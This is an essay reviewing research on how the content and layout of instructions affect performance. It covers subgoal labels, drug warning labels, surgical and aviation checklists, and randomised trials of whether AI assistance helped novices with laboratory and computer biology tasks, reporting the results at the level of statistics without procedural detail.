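*The effects of examples and principles in instructions for computer software* (Catrambone, 1991) summarises earlier work in which computer novices followed either general instructions or ones written for particular tasks. The novices with general instructions took longer over their first tasks, but they later coped better with new tasks and tended to do better in the long run.

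This ability to carry a procedure over to a new task is usually called *transfer*. *The effects of timing of exposure to principles and procedural instruction specificity* (2015) reports the same pattern for finding faults in a simulated electrical circuit. Detailed steps helped people during training, while general steps helped them in the test afterwards. Studying the principles before training also improved test results, but only for people given detailed steps. This may be because people given general steps already had to work out how the circuit behaved.

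*Improving Problem Solving with Subgoal Labels in Expository Text and Worked Examples* (Margulieux and Catrambone, 2016) draws on Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone's 2011 review of this research to describe both sides of the trade-off. Worked examples are easy to understand and apply to similar problems, but the concrete features that make them easy also tie them to one context, so people who rely on them often can't handle a new problem. Abstract instructions cover more cases, but learners have trouble applying them to any particular one. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone also argue that combining general and specific instructions can ease this trade-off, although the 76-second group in the word-processor experiment shows that a combination can backfire.

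Most readers are on the "easy to use" side of this trade-off. Redish's *Reading to Learn to Do* draws on her work with businesses and government agencies to argue that people read to do something far more often than they read to learn. Someone who asks an assistant how to bleed a radiator wants the radiator to heat properly, and probably won't remember the steps by next winter.

The trade-off makes specific detail the obvious concern on risky subjects, because it helps most with a first attempt. But that benefit depends on the reader's situation matching the one the writer had in mind. Someone whose radiator has a different valve has to adapt the steps, and may get more from the explanation than from the exact instructions. If a developer removed every quantity from an answer but left the full explanation, the answer would therefore be less actionable for a beginner, but perhaps not much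 less so for someone who could work out the quantities.

### Subgoal labels

Subgoal labels, headings that name the purpose of a group of steps, are the hardest to classify as layout or content. Margulieux and Catrambone tested them on 120 students with little or no programming experience, who learned to make phone apps by dragging blocks of code together. The students read a general text about making apps, watched a video of someone building a fortune-telling app, and then built it themselves from a step-by-step guide. For some students, the video and the guide had labels. For instance, "Create Component" appeared above the two steps for adding a caption to the screen, and "Set Properties" above the two for filling in its text and name. For some, the general text had the same labels. The materials were otherwise identical.

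The main test asked students to write down the steps for four new features, such as making a ball change to a random colour when it hit something. They could not look back at the instructions. Margulieux and Catrambone (2014), in *Improving Programming Instruction with Subgoal Labeled Instructional Text*, an earlier account of the same work, give the average scores out of 22:

| Labels on the general text | Labels on the worked example | Average score |
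|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 16.4 |
| No | Yes | 9.8 |
| Yes | No | 5.6 |
| No | No | 5.5 |

A few two-word headings tripled the score when they appeared in both places, but did not raise it when they appeared only in the general text. Headings in the general text did help students identify what the steps of a solution were for. When students had to group the steps of an expert's solution and describe each group, more than half of the descriptions from students whose text had headings gave the correct function, compared with fewer than a tenth from the others.

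These differences are very large for this kind of research. Margulieux and Catrambone put the usual benefit of subgoal labels at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but here students with labelled examples did better than those without by about 1.5.

A second experiment let 120 other students keep the instructions during the test, which is closer to how people use an AI answer. Most of the advantage disappeared. Students with labels in both places averaged 10.5, and the other three groups averaged between 6.3 and 7.2. Labels on the worked example alone no longer made a reliable difference. Margulieux and Catrambone suggest that such labels help people see past the details of one example, and that people need this help less when they can look up the general text. Oddly, the best group scored 6 points lower with the instructions available than the matching group in the first experiment had without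 them, and comparing two separate groups of students can't explain why.

Some of the benefit may have come from easier navigation, as the theory of layout predicts. In the first experiment, students with labelled examples finished the instruction period in 20.9 minutes, while the rest took 23.7. Margulieux and Catrambone think the labels may have helped students remember several steps at a time and find their place in the guide again. But in the second experiment, labels on the example had no overall effect on this time, so the evidence for a navigation benefit is weak.

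The design can't show how much of the effect came from the meaning of the labels, because it had no group whose steps were split in the same places under empty headings such as "Part 1" and "Part 2". If students in such a group had done as well, the effect would have come from splitting up the steps. The results on describing an expert's solution suggest that meaning mattered a good deal, because a heading like "Part 2" doesn't tell students what a group of steps is for. Subgoal labels are therefore both formatting and content, so an assistant that removed the headings from an answer would also remove some of its content.

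### Drug labels with one step or several

Breaking a task into single steps is standard advice, sometimes justified by a study of prescription warnings. In *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) showed eight common warning labels to 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Louisiana and asked what each one meant. Patients at every level of literacy did better with single-step labels than with multi-step ones. Overall, patients correctly interpreted the five single-step labels about 65% of the time on average, and the three multi-step labels about 17% of the time.

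The study compared eight different messages without varying their layout, so it doesn't show that short, separate steps are easier to understand. The easiest message was "Take with food", which 84% of patients understood. The hardest, at 8%, warned against taking dairy products, antacids or iron preparations within an hour of the medicine. It contains more information than the first, and moving the line breaks wouldn't change that.

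The hard labels differed from the easy ones in several ways. They were written at a seventh- to twelfth-grade reading level, while four of the five single-step labels were at fifth grade or below. The label about sunlight was classed as multi-step but contains only one instruction, to avoid long exposure, in a sentence full of long words. After adjusting for literacy, age and other factors, Davis and colleagues found that the odds of a wrong interpretation were 12.9 times as high for labels at eighth grade or above as for those at third grade or below.

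The scoring also penalised longer messages, because an answer counted as correct only if it covered every part of the label. Suppose a patient has a 65% chance of explaining any one instruction correctly, and the chances are independent. The chance of explaining all three parts of "Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date)" is then 0.65³, or about 27%, even if combining the parts makes none of them harder to explain. The actual figure was about 17%, so under these assumptions the scoring rule accounts for most of the fall from 65%.

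Short words didn't guarantee that patients understood a label either. "For external use only" has a single step and the lowest reading level of any label except "Take with food", yet only 8% of the patients with low literacy understood it. Davis and colleagues suggest that it fails to state a clear action and relies on an unfamiliar idea. Changing the format would not fix these problems, because they are in the content.

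The study is good evidence that people struggle when instructions contain more information and harder words. A test of layout would print the same refrigeration label on one line for some patients and on three lines for comparable patients, then ask both groups to explain it.

### Setting content beside layout

These results can seldom be compared with those from the experiments on lists and paragraphs to see whether content or layout matters more, because the measures differ. Davis and colleagues counted correct explanations of different messages, whereas Morrow compared lists with paragraphs for medication instructions, so their scores have no common scale. Catrambone and Wachman timed people who couldn't see the instructions as they worked, and nobody ran the same deletion tasks with the instructions in two layouts.

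Two findings on headings can be roughly compared. Duggan and Payne's titles over groups of video-recorder steps had no clear effect on errors, whereas subgoal labels had a large effect on app-building. These results may not conflict, because the video-recorder students were repeating a procedure they had been given, while the app students were inventing steps for new problems. A label that names the purpose of a step should matter more for the second kind of task.

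Only Schorr and Glock varied content and presentation in one experiment and measured both in the same way. From their analysis one can work out how much of the variation between students each factor accounts for:

| | Uncorrected errors | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit or general information | 7% | 0.1% |
| Text, pictures or both | 6% | 40% |

Presentation clearly affected speed, and students who had only text were much slower than the rest. Content had a statistically significant effect on errors and presentation did not (*p* = 0.095), but the shares are too close to conclude that only content affects accuracy. Students who had only pictures were less likely to put parts in the wrong place, but more likely to leave parts out or build something flimsy.

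Replacing text with pictures is a much bigger change than replacing a paragraph with a list, and it also changes the information. Schorr and Glock proposed that earlier studies had disagreed about text and pictures because nobody had checked which version's information was more explicit.

The size of the content effect also depends on how much the experimenter takes out. Schorr and Glock changed some verbs and got a difference of about one error. If they had deleted the part names, hardly anyone would have finished the cart. Layout has a narrower range of effects, since even the worst arrangement of a complete text contains everything the reader needs. Content will therefore almost always matter more than layout if the content changes are large enough, but knowing this is little help in judging whether a particular answer would be harder to use as prose.

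A fairer test would vary layout and completeness independently. The bookcase experiment would need a fourth group, given the bare instructions as a paragraph, so that both versions were tested in both layouts. If numbered steps help by making the next instruction easier to find, they should help more with the complete version, because the instruction the builder finds there gives enough detail to act on.

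## Checklists in hospitals and cockpits

The bare bookcase instructions would leave a novice stuck, but they could work as a checklist for a joiner who builds bookcases every week. The joiner knows how to square a frame and only risks forgetting to do it before nailing on the back. A checklist is meant to remind trained people of things they already know how to do, so it can leave out most of what step-by-step instructions have to include for a novice.

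The Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 2008, shows how much a checklist can omit. Surgical teams go through its 19 items aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that a pulse oximeter (a sensor that measures oxygen in the blood) is on the patient and working, and that the count of needles and sponges is complete. The items don't explain how to read an oximeter or what to do about a missing sponge. People can skip a step they know well because of distraction, fatigue, overload or complacency, all of which Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 1995, gives as reasons why flight crews miss steps.

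Emergency checklists are closer to instructions. An anaesthetist may see few cardiac arrests during surgery, so aids for these crises include drug doses and possible causes that the reader may not remember. Airline emergency checklists likewise guide pilots through procedures they mostly haven't memorised. These aids supply missing facts, but they are written for people who can already insert a drip or fly the aircraft.

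### Three studies of the surgical checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 surgical patients, introduced the checklist at each hospital over a week to a month, and then followed another 3,955 patients. Complications fell by more than a third, and deaths by nearly half. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist programme within weeks.

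Starting in July 2010, the Ontario government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with surgery in the three months after. It found no significant fall in deaths or complications across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The checklists might therefore have prevented as many as a fifth of deaths, but a reduction as large as the one in the eight cities is very unlikely.

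Both studies compared earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the results. This weakness is common. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies, none of them randomised. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used a stronger design, a stepped-wedge trial. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in random order. The staggered starts let the researchers separate the checklist's effect from any general improvement over the same months.

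| Study | Comparison | Complications, without and with the list | Deaths, without and with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 11.0%, 7.0% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 3.86%, 3.82% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Random starting order, 5 specialties | 19.9%, 11.5% | 1.6%, 1.0% |

The fall in deaths in the Norwegian trial could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.151), but the fall in complications is harder to dismiss. The 11.5% covers only the 2,263 procedures in which staff completed all three parts of the list, which might make the list look more effective than it was if teams skipped parts in the most difficult cases. When the researchers counted all 3,083 procedures after the list was introduced, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the completed lists.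 The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic surgery rising from 33% of procedures to 55%, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for specialty and other differences. The remaining concern is that the trial randomised only five groups.

### Why the results differ

Different things seem to have happened at different hospitals in the eight-city study. At one hospital in a lower-income country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96% and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if staff had been forgetting or delaying an effective treatment. At another hospital, in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Reminders about the six safety steps that the researchers tracked can't explain that improvement, because the share of patients who received all six barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%.

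Teamwork is one possible explanation, because the list came with new routines. Every hospital had to introduce a formal pause for team members to give their names and roles and discuss the operation, and a debriefing at the end. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research that linked such briefings to far fewer complications and deaths. Staff also received lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and local leaders learned where their hospital was falling short. Three hospitals also had to change where patients received their antibiotics.

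The Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they know they are being studied, could also explain the fall in complications. The fall was just as clear after the researchers adjusted for whether a data collector was in the operating room. This doesn't rule the effect out, because staff could still have known about the study when no observer was present.

Ontario's hospitals didn't have to provide formal team training before they reported on their use of the list. They reported using it in at least 98% of procedures after June 2010, but Urbach and colleagues suggest that staff may not have used it properly. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health made a similar point in an editorial, and The Hospitalist put the doubt about these figures in its headline, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where staff completed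 the whole list in only 39% of procedures after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it, though this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a team may leave the list unfinished when a patient is already doing badly.

Poor training does not fully explain the result, since 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the list. The Ontario patients were also at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. About 61% of their procedures were outpatient surgery, compared with roughly 10% in the eight cities. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients either. Some people who had helped Canadian hospitals adopt the list objected to the study's methods in a Longwoods commentary and feared that publishing the study would harm patients.

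The Ontario data also show how easily a study of one hospital could mislead. After adopting a checklist, six of the 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would show a significant change by chance alone. Researchers at one of the six could have published a success story, while those at one of the three might not have published anything.

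These studies compared ordinary practice with a checklist plus any training and new routines that came with it. No hospital had the team read the same 19 items aloud from a paragraph, so the studies didn't test layout. The results do show that a good list isn't enough by itself, since similar lists were followed by large improvements in some hospitals and no detectable change in others.

### What goes wrong in the cockpit

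Aviation researchers had studied unused and misused checklists long before the surgical version existed. Degani and Wiener examined the lists that crews use on routine flights in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a study for NASA. In *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), a later paper from the same field research, they note that accident reports often cite misused or unused checklists as a major contributing factor. They looked at the lists' format and length, how crews used them, and the crews' human limitations.

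Some of the problems were with how checklists looked. The US Safety Board had recommended that the aviation regulator set standards for checklist typography, and Degani wrote a separate report on the subject in 1992. But AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) reports that the NASA researchers also found social reasons why pilots misused or ignored checklists. The 1990 report discusses the pressure to keep flights moving and airline mergers, which affected both the design of the lists and how crews used them. Larger type would make a list easier to read in dim light, but it wouldn't stop a pilot from skipping it to leave on time.

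Hospitals have had similar trouble. *Cognitive Aids*, a review of design advice for medicine, reports that haphazard introduction and overuse of checklists have led to "checklist fatigue". It also warns that what works for one kind of aid in one setting may not work elsewhere. Evidence from hospitals and cockpits may therefore not apply to a chatbot's answers.

### Emergencies in a simulator

*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested checklists with a mannequin because researchers can't randomly withhold help from patients in cardiac arrest. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals handled 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23%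 without them, and every team did better with them.

This trial provides much clearer evidence of cause and effect than the surgical studies, because the same people worked with and without the checklist within a short time. But without it they worked from memory, so the checklist added both information and layout. The trial did not test a plain paragraph containing the same steps, which might have worked nearly as well or might have been useless to people under that much stress.

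*Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?* reports an Australian trial in which an emergency handbook reduced errors by 54% overall. The teams differed in experience, and every group made at least 20% fewer errors with the handbook. In a German trial, *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, 80 teams of doctors in training managed 240 simulated emergencies. Access to an aid reduced the risk of missing an essential step by only 9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 15%. The German figures imply that teams missed about 60% of essential steps without an aid and about half with one.

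This is partly because some teams didn't follow their assignment. Among those that did, the reduction was 17 points, or 28%, which is still well below the reduction of nearly three-quarters in the Boston trial. That comparison is rough because the emergencies and the scoring differed. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that the least experienced people gain most from a written aid. The German doctors may have had trouble using the aid under pressure, or may have lacked the practice to carry out what they read. In 4% of cases they picked the aid for the wrong emergency, a diagnostic error that rearranging the steps can't fix.

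### The same emergency aid in two layouts

A few trials come closer to isolating the effect of layout by giving clinicians two versions of the same aid. Marshall, Sanderson and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of two cognitive aid designs on team functioning*, tested cards for treating a severe allergic reaction during surgery. One card was a linear list and the other a branching flowchart, with wording as similar as the space allowed. Each of 24 Australian teams treated three simulated reactions, one with each card and one without a card.

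Observers rated teamwork higher with the linear card, perhaps because one person could easily read out an item while others responded, but teams did not complete more critical tasks with it. Many of those tasks left no room for improvement. For example, every team in the analysis gave the right first dose of adrenaline, even with no card. Starting an adrenaline infusion was harder. Six of 15 teams did so without a card, compared with 10 of 15 with the linear card and 10 of 15 with the flowchart.

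The analysis left out nine of the 24 teams because they had not used the card, or had not read from it aloud, in both of the scenarios where they had one. The remaining teams were therefore the ones most willing to use a card as intended. All the teams knew they would face allergic reactions and had attended a half-hour presentation on the guidelines and the cards. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show which layout was better for completing tasks.

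van Haperen, Kemper and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle* *Designs*, made missed steps their main measure. Two Dutch university hospitals had produced emergency manuals with the same content. One manual grouped its text into blocks such as "Direct actions", with colour-coded tabs. The other went step by step, and its designers had worked with the Dutch air force and based it on the emergency checklist for the Chinook helicopter. Each of 27 teams used both manuals, in random order, on different simulated emergencies.

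Teams typically missed 27% of the steps with the grouped manual and 29% with the step-by-step one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). When they could choose a manual for their final scenario, 21 of the 27 teams took the grouped one. As in the experiments on medicine labels, people clearly preferred one format, but their scores didn't show that it worked better.

The same trial reports a larger benefit from having any manual, with missed steps falling from 33% to 21%. That comparison is less reliable than the one between layouts, because every team did the scenario without a manual first, before any practice in the simulator. The 21% is also lower than the typical result for either manual in the middle scenarios, so it seems to come from the last scenario, when teams had practised three times and had their preferred manual.

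Layout makes a clearer difference when a clinician only needs to find one fact. In *Matching design to use* (2019), Clebone, Burian and Tung use the term "sampling" for when someone who knows the treatment consults the aid only for a particular item, such as a dose. They designed two aids with labelled, colour-coded clusters and left out step numbers, which they considered distracting. Anaesthesia staff typically found the requested information in 4.7 seconds with one aid and 6.3 with the other, compared with 12.7 seconds with a traditional step-by-step aid. In *Does cognitive aid app design influence the speed of actions* (2024), Still and Clebone found a similar gap between two apps containing identical information, with times of 6 seconds for the grouped version and 10.5 for a plain list. They tested only eight clinicians, who sat at a desk and already knew what they were looking for.

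*RapidRead*, which also found that redesigned crisis checklists led to faster answers, describes real checklist use as "fragmented and bursty". Van Haperen and colleagues cite research suggesting that novices get more from a step-by-step guide, while specialists tend to look for specific items. This complicates the earlier argument for numbering, because a heading that shows where the doses are helps an anaesthetist who only wants a dose, but a step number doesn't.

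Saving six seconds could matter in an emergency, but these trials haven't shown that it leads to fewer missed steps. They compared two structured layouts, and none included an ordinary paragraph. A dense block of prose might have done much worse than either layout.

### Remembering a step and being able to do it

The simulator trials and the Norwegian trial are good evidence that checklists can reduce omissions among trained people who have the right equipment and setting. Even the poorer hospitals in the eight-city study already had pulse oximeters and antibiotics, but staff used them inconsistently, and the checklist prompted them to use what they had. Without those supplies, or an anaesthetist who knew how to respond to a falling oxygen reading, the same prompts would have achieved much less.

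A checklist helps people more when they already have the skills for the job. As a rough calculation, suppose a checklist reduces forgotten steps from 23% to 6%, as in the Boston trial. A team that can perform every step correctly will then complete 94% of them instead of 77%, a gain of 17 percentage points. Someone who can perform only 30% of the steps correctly, and forgets them at the same rates, will go from completing about 23% of the steps to about 28%, a gain of 5 points. If the job requires every step to succeed, that person will still fail with the checklist.

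The calculation treats the list only as a reminder. A novice could also learn from the list that a step exists, and might then look up how to do it. That could be a real benefit, but it would come from the list's content, and a paragraph naming the same steps would provide it too. None of the trials here tested untrained people, so they can't show how large that benefit is. Laboratory trials with novices provide more direct evidence.

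## Trials of whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work

Uplift trials usually compare people who have an AI system and the internet with people who have only the internet. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in ability and motivation, so if their success differs by more than chance would explain, access to the AI probably caused the difference. When the task of concern is hazardous, researchers substitute a safe one that needs similar skills.

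*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends substitute tasks with high "resolution", which few or no people can complete without AI, because AI has little room to help if most of the internet group can finish the task. But if almost everyone fails with AI too, a trial needs a huge number of participants to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The largest laboratory trial so far had this problem.

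### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-hazard stand-ins throughout. Participants were given the goal of each task but no instructions for reaching it.

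Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off, so blocked answers probably don't explain much of the results.

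The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The success rates below follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues give for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
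| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (*p* = 0.059), and AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users and 63% of internet users grew cells successfully (*p* = 0.025). This result is promising, but it leaves out people who quit, and the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

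The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 AI users would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

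To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates the probability of different effect sizes from the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is more useful as a guide to future trials than as a finding in its own right. It does make a very large benefit unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

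They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, which a slightly larger share of the internet group completed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, reports 16 of 17 steps. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small lead in starting the task can carry through to the later steps. Some of the early steps were also easy, such as reporting that one had begun or asking for materials, even the wrong ones.

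The result lowered some estimates of risk. According to METR, which evaluates AI systems and published one organiser's lessons from the trial, the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the result and one another's predictions. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

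### Good steps and wrong answers

AI users gained most over the internet group in growing cells, a task for which they readily got step-by-step instructions. But the internet group could read laboratory suppliers' websites, which often give numbered steps too, so both groups probably worked from lists much of the time. The AI may have helped in ways other than format, by producing suitable instructions faster, adapting them to what the person had already done, or answering questions when something went wrong.

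Assembling DNA was different because participants first had to work out which materials would fit together, and the models often got this wrong. AI users made their first request for materials sooner than internet users, but were no better at requesting the correct ones. The planners had expected AI to help most on this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, but less than a fifth of each group succeeded.

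*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, which suggests that many in the AI group failed at this task because they chose the wrong materials or method. The failures had first looked like a lack of manual skill, because the trial recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who requested any materials as having asked for the correct ones, yet only 12 finished. However, many had requested several wrong items along with the right ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that, for their last attempt, 27 had chosen a wrong combination and another four an unsuitable method, which left 29 whose plan could have worked.

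Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% for the original count of 56. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who can spot a good plan may also be better at carrying it out. The counts also cover only the AI group, so by themselves they don't show that its members chose worse plans than they would have found online.

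The reanalysis is still the most useful evidence from the trial about formatting. Splitting a wrong plan into numbered steps does not correct it, and a person who follows the steps carefully will carry out the wrong plan more faithfully. The obstacle for those 31 people was the content of the plan, and they needed accurate operational detail, as in the experiments that varied the content of instructions.

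People who used the AI more were not clearly better at growing cells either. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day per person, but individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. Participants chose how much to use the AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. Across both groups, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with nearly double the odds of success.

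Between week 2 and week 8, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while internet users became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably not just reacting to hard tasks.

### What people learn by watching

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video is better than text at conveying some laboratory skills, such as avoiding contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Such skills are tacit knowledge, like the twist in Farkas's oyster example, and numbering the steps wouldn't convey them.

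Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) note in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment needs, which can make the term too broad. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, the SecureBio scientists argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on lab inexperience as a defence. Their argument rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, but the trial gives it some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although specialists had thought this kind of skill usually requires a mentor. Some knowledge that is hard to put into words can evidently be learned in eight weeks with videos and unlimited attempts.

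A beginner who lacks a fact can also look much like one who lacks skill, which is partly why the DNA result was easy to misread.

While designing the much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers first let volunteers talk to ChatGPT by voice and show it their workbench on camera, expecting beginners to prefer this to reading. The volunteers mostly found this distracting and went back to text. ChatGPT's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. This doesn't contradict the YouTube finding, because the camera only showed ChatGPT what the volunteers were doing and didn't give them a correct demonstration to watch, as a recorded video does.

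In the trial, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day biology procedure. Five used ChatGPT o1, a text model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the AI users completed the procedure, compared with one of the internet users. If AI made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still arise about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and a chemical test confirmed the intended product for three AI users and two internet users. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so these figures don't show what people could have done without that help.

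Some users complained that o1 gave too much detail and that searching through its long answers slowed them down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* doesn't describe how those answers were formatted. The complaint fits the theory that people reading while they work lose time whenever they have to search the text, although a shorter answer might have helped more than a better formatted one.

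### Tasks on a computer

AI made a much larger difference when people only had to produce answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions and computer tasks. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten novices from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without AI.

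Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so it is larger than the gain in accuracy, which was roughly 3.5-fold. People with AI did better in seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts who had only the internet in three of the four sets that had expert scores.

In the eighth set, everyone received the published paper that contained the key information. People without AI scored 0.58 on average and people with AI scored 0.53, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handing out the paper changed the job from finding knowledge to interpreting it. If so, much of the AI's advantage elsewhere came from supplying content. Breaking difficult material into clear steps should still have helped people interpret a dense paper, but there was no visible gain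 from using AI. This is weak evidence against a layout effect because the models didn't automatically receive the paper, some refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to participants.

AI access also changed how people wrote. Their answers were 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists, ran about 38 words longer, and scored slightly lower on automated ratings of clarity. Zhang and colleagues think many answers included text taken from the models. The group with AI access wrote more lists and gave more correct answers, though nobody had been asked to write a list. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that organising a problem into steps had helped people solve it, when both the lists and the correct answers could have come from the AI.

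### Why the two kinds of task diverge

People in both studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of model can't explain the gap between these results and the laboratory trial's. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed, but the 3.5-fold gain on the computer tasks is above the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory work.

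People can submit a model's answer for a written task, but not for a laboratory task that requires living cells. In the computer study, about 80% of the AI users got direct answers to important questions, and they would often have scored higher by submitting more of what the model had written. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, the best model working alone scored 0.61, while people using AI scored 0.42.

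Questions are also harder to ask in the lab. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using precise technical language and including the facts needed to answer them. A novice with a cloudy flask may not know that cloudiness matters, what to call it, or that the question should include what happened the day before. They also may not recognise a bad reply. In the computer study, when AI users said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time (about 35% for people without AI).

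Laboratory work also requires many steps to succeed in sequence, and some people are better at it than others. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, we would expect about two people in each group to do both. At least four AI users and five internet users did. This suggests that a few people were good at laboratory work in general, with or without AI, and may have needed AI's instructions least.

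The gap also affects experienced researchers. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Professional scientists already know what to ask and how to handle the equipment, so inexperience can't fully explain the gap.

### What AI access bundles together

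None of these trials assigned a format. Hong and colleagues state that access to AI was the only factor they investigated. People in their AI group could choose any model from the three companies, switch between models and ask for answers in any form. The Los Alamos researchers encouraged people to use ChatGPT's research mode but did not prescribe a layout, and participants in the computer study could choose among several models.

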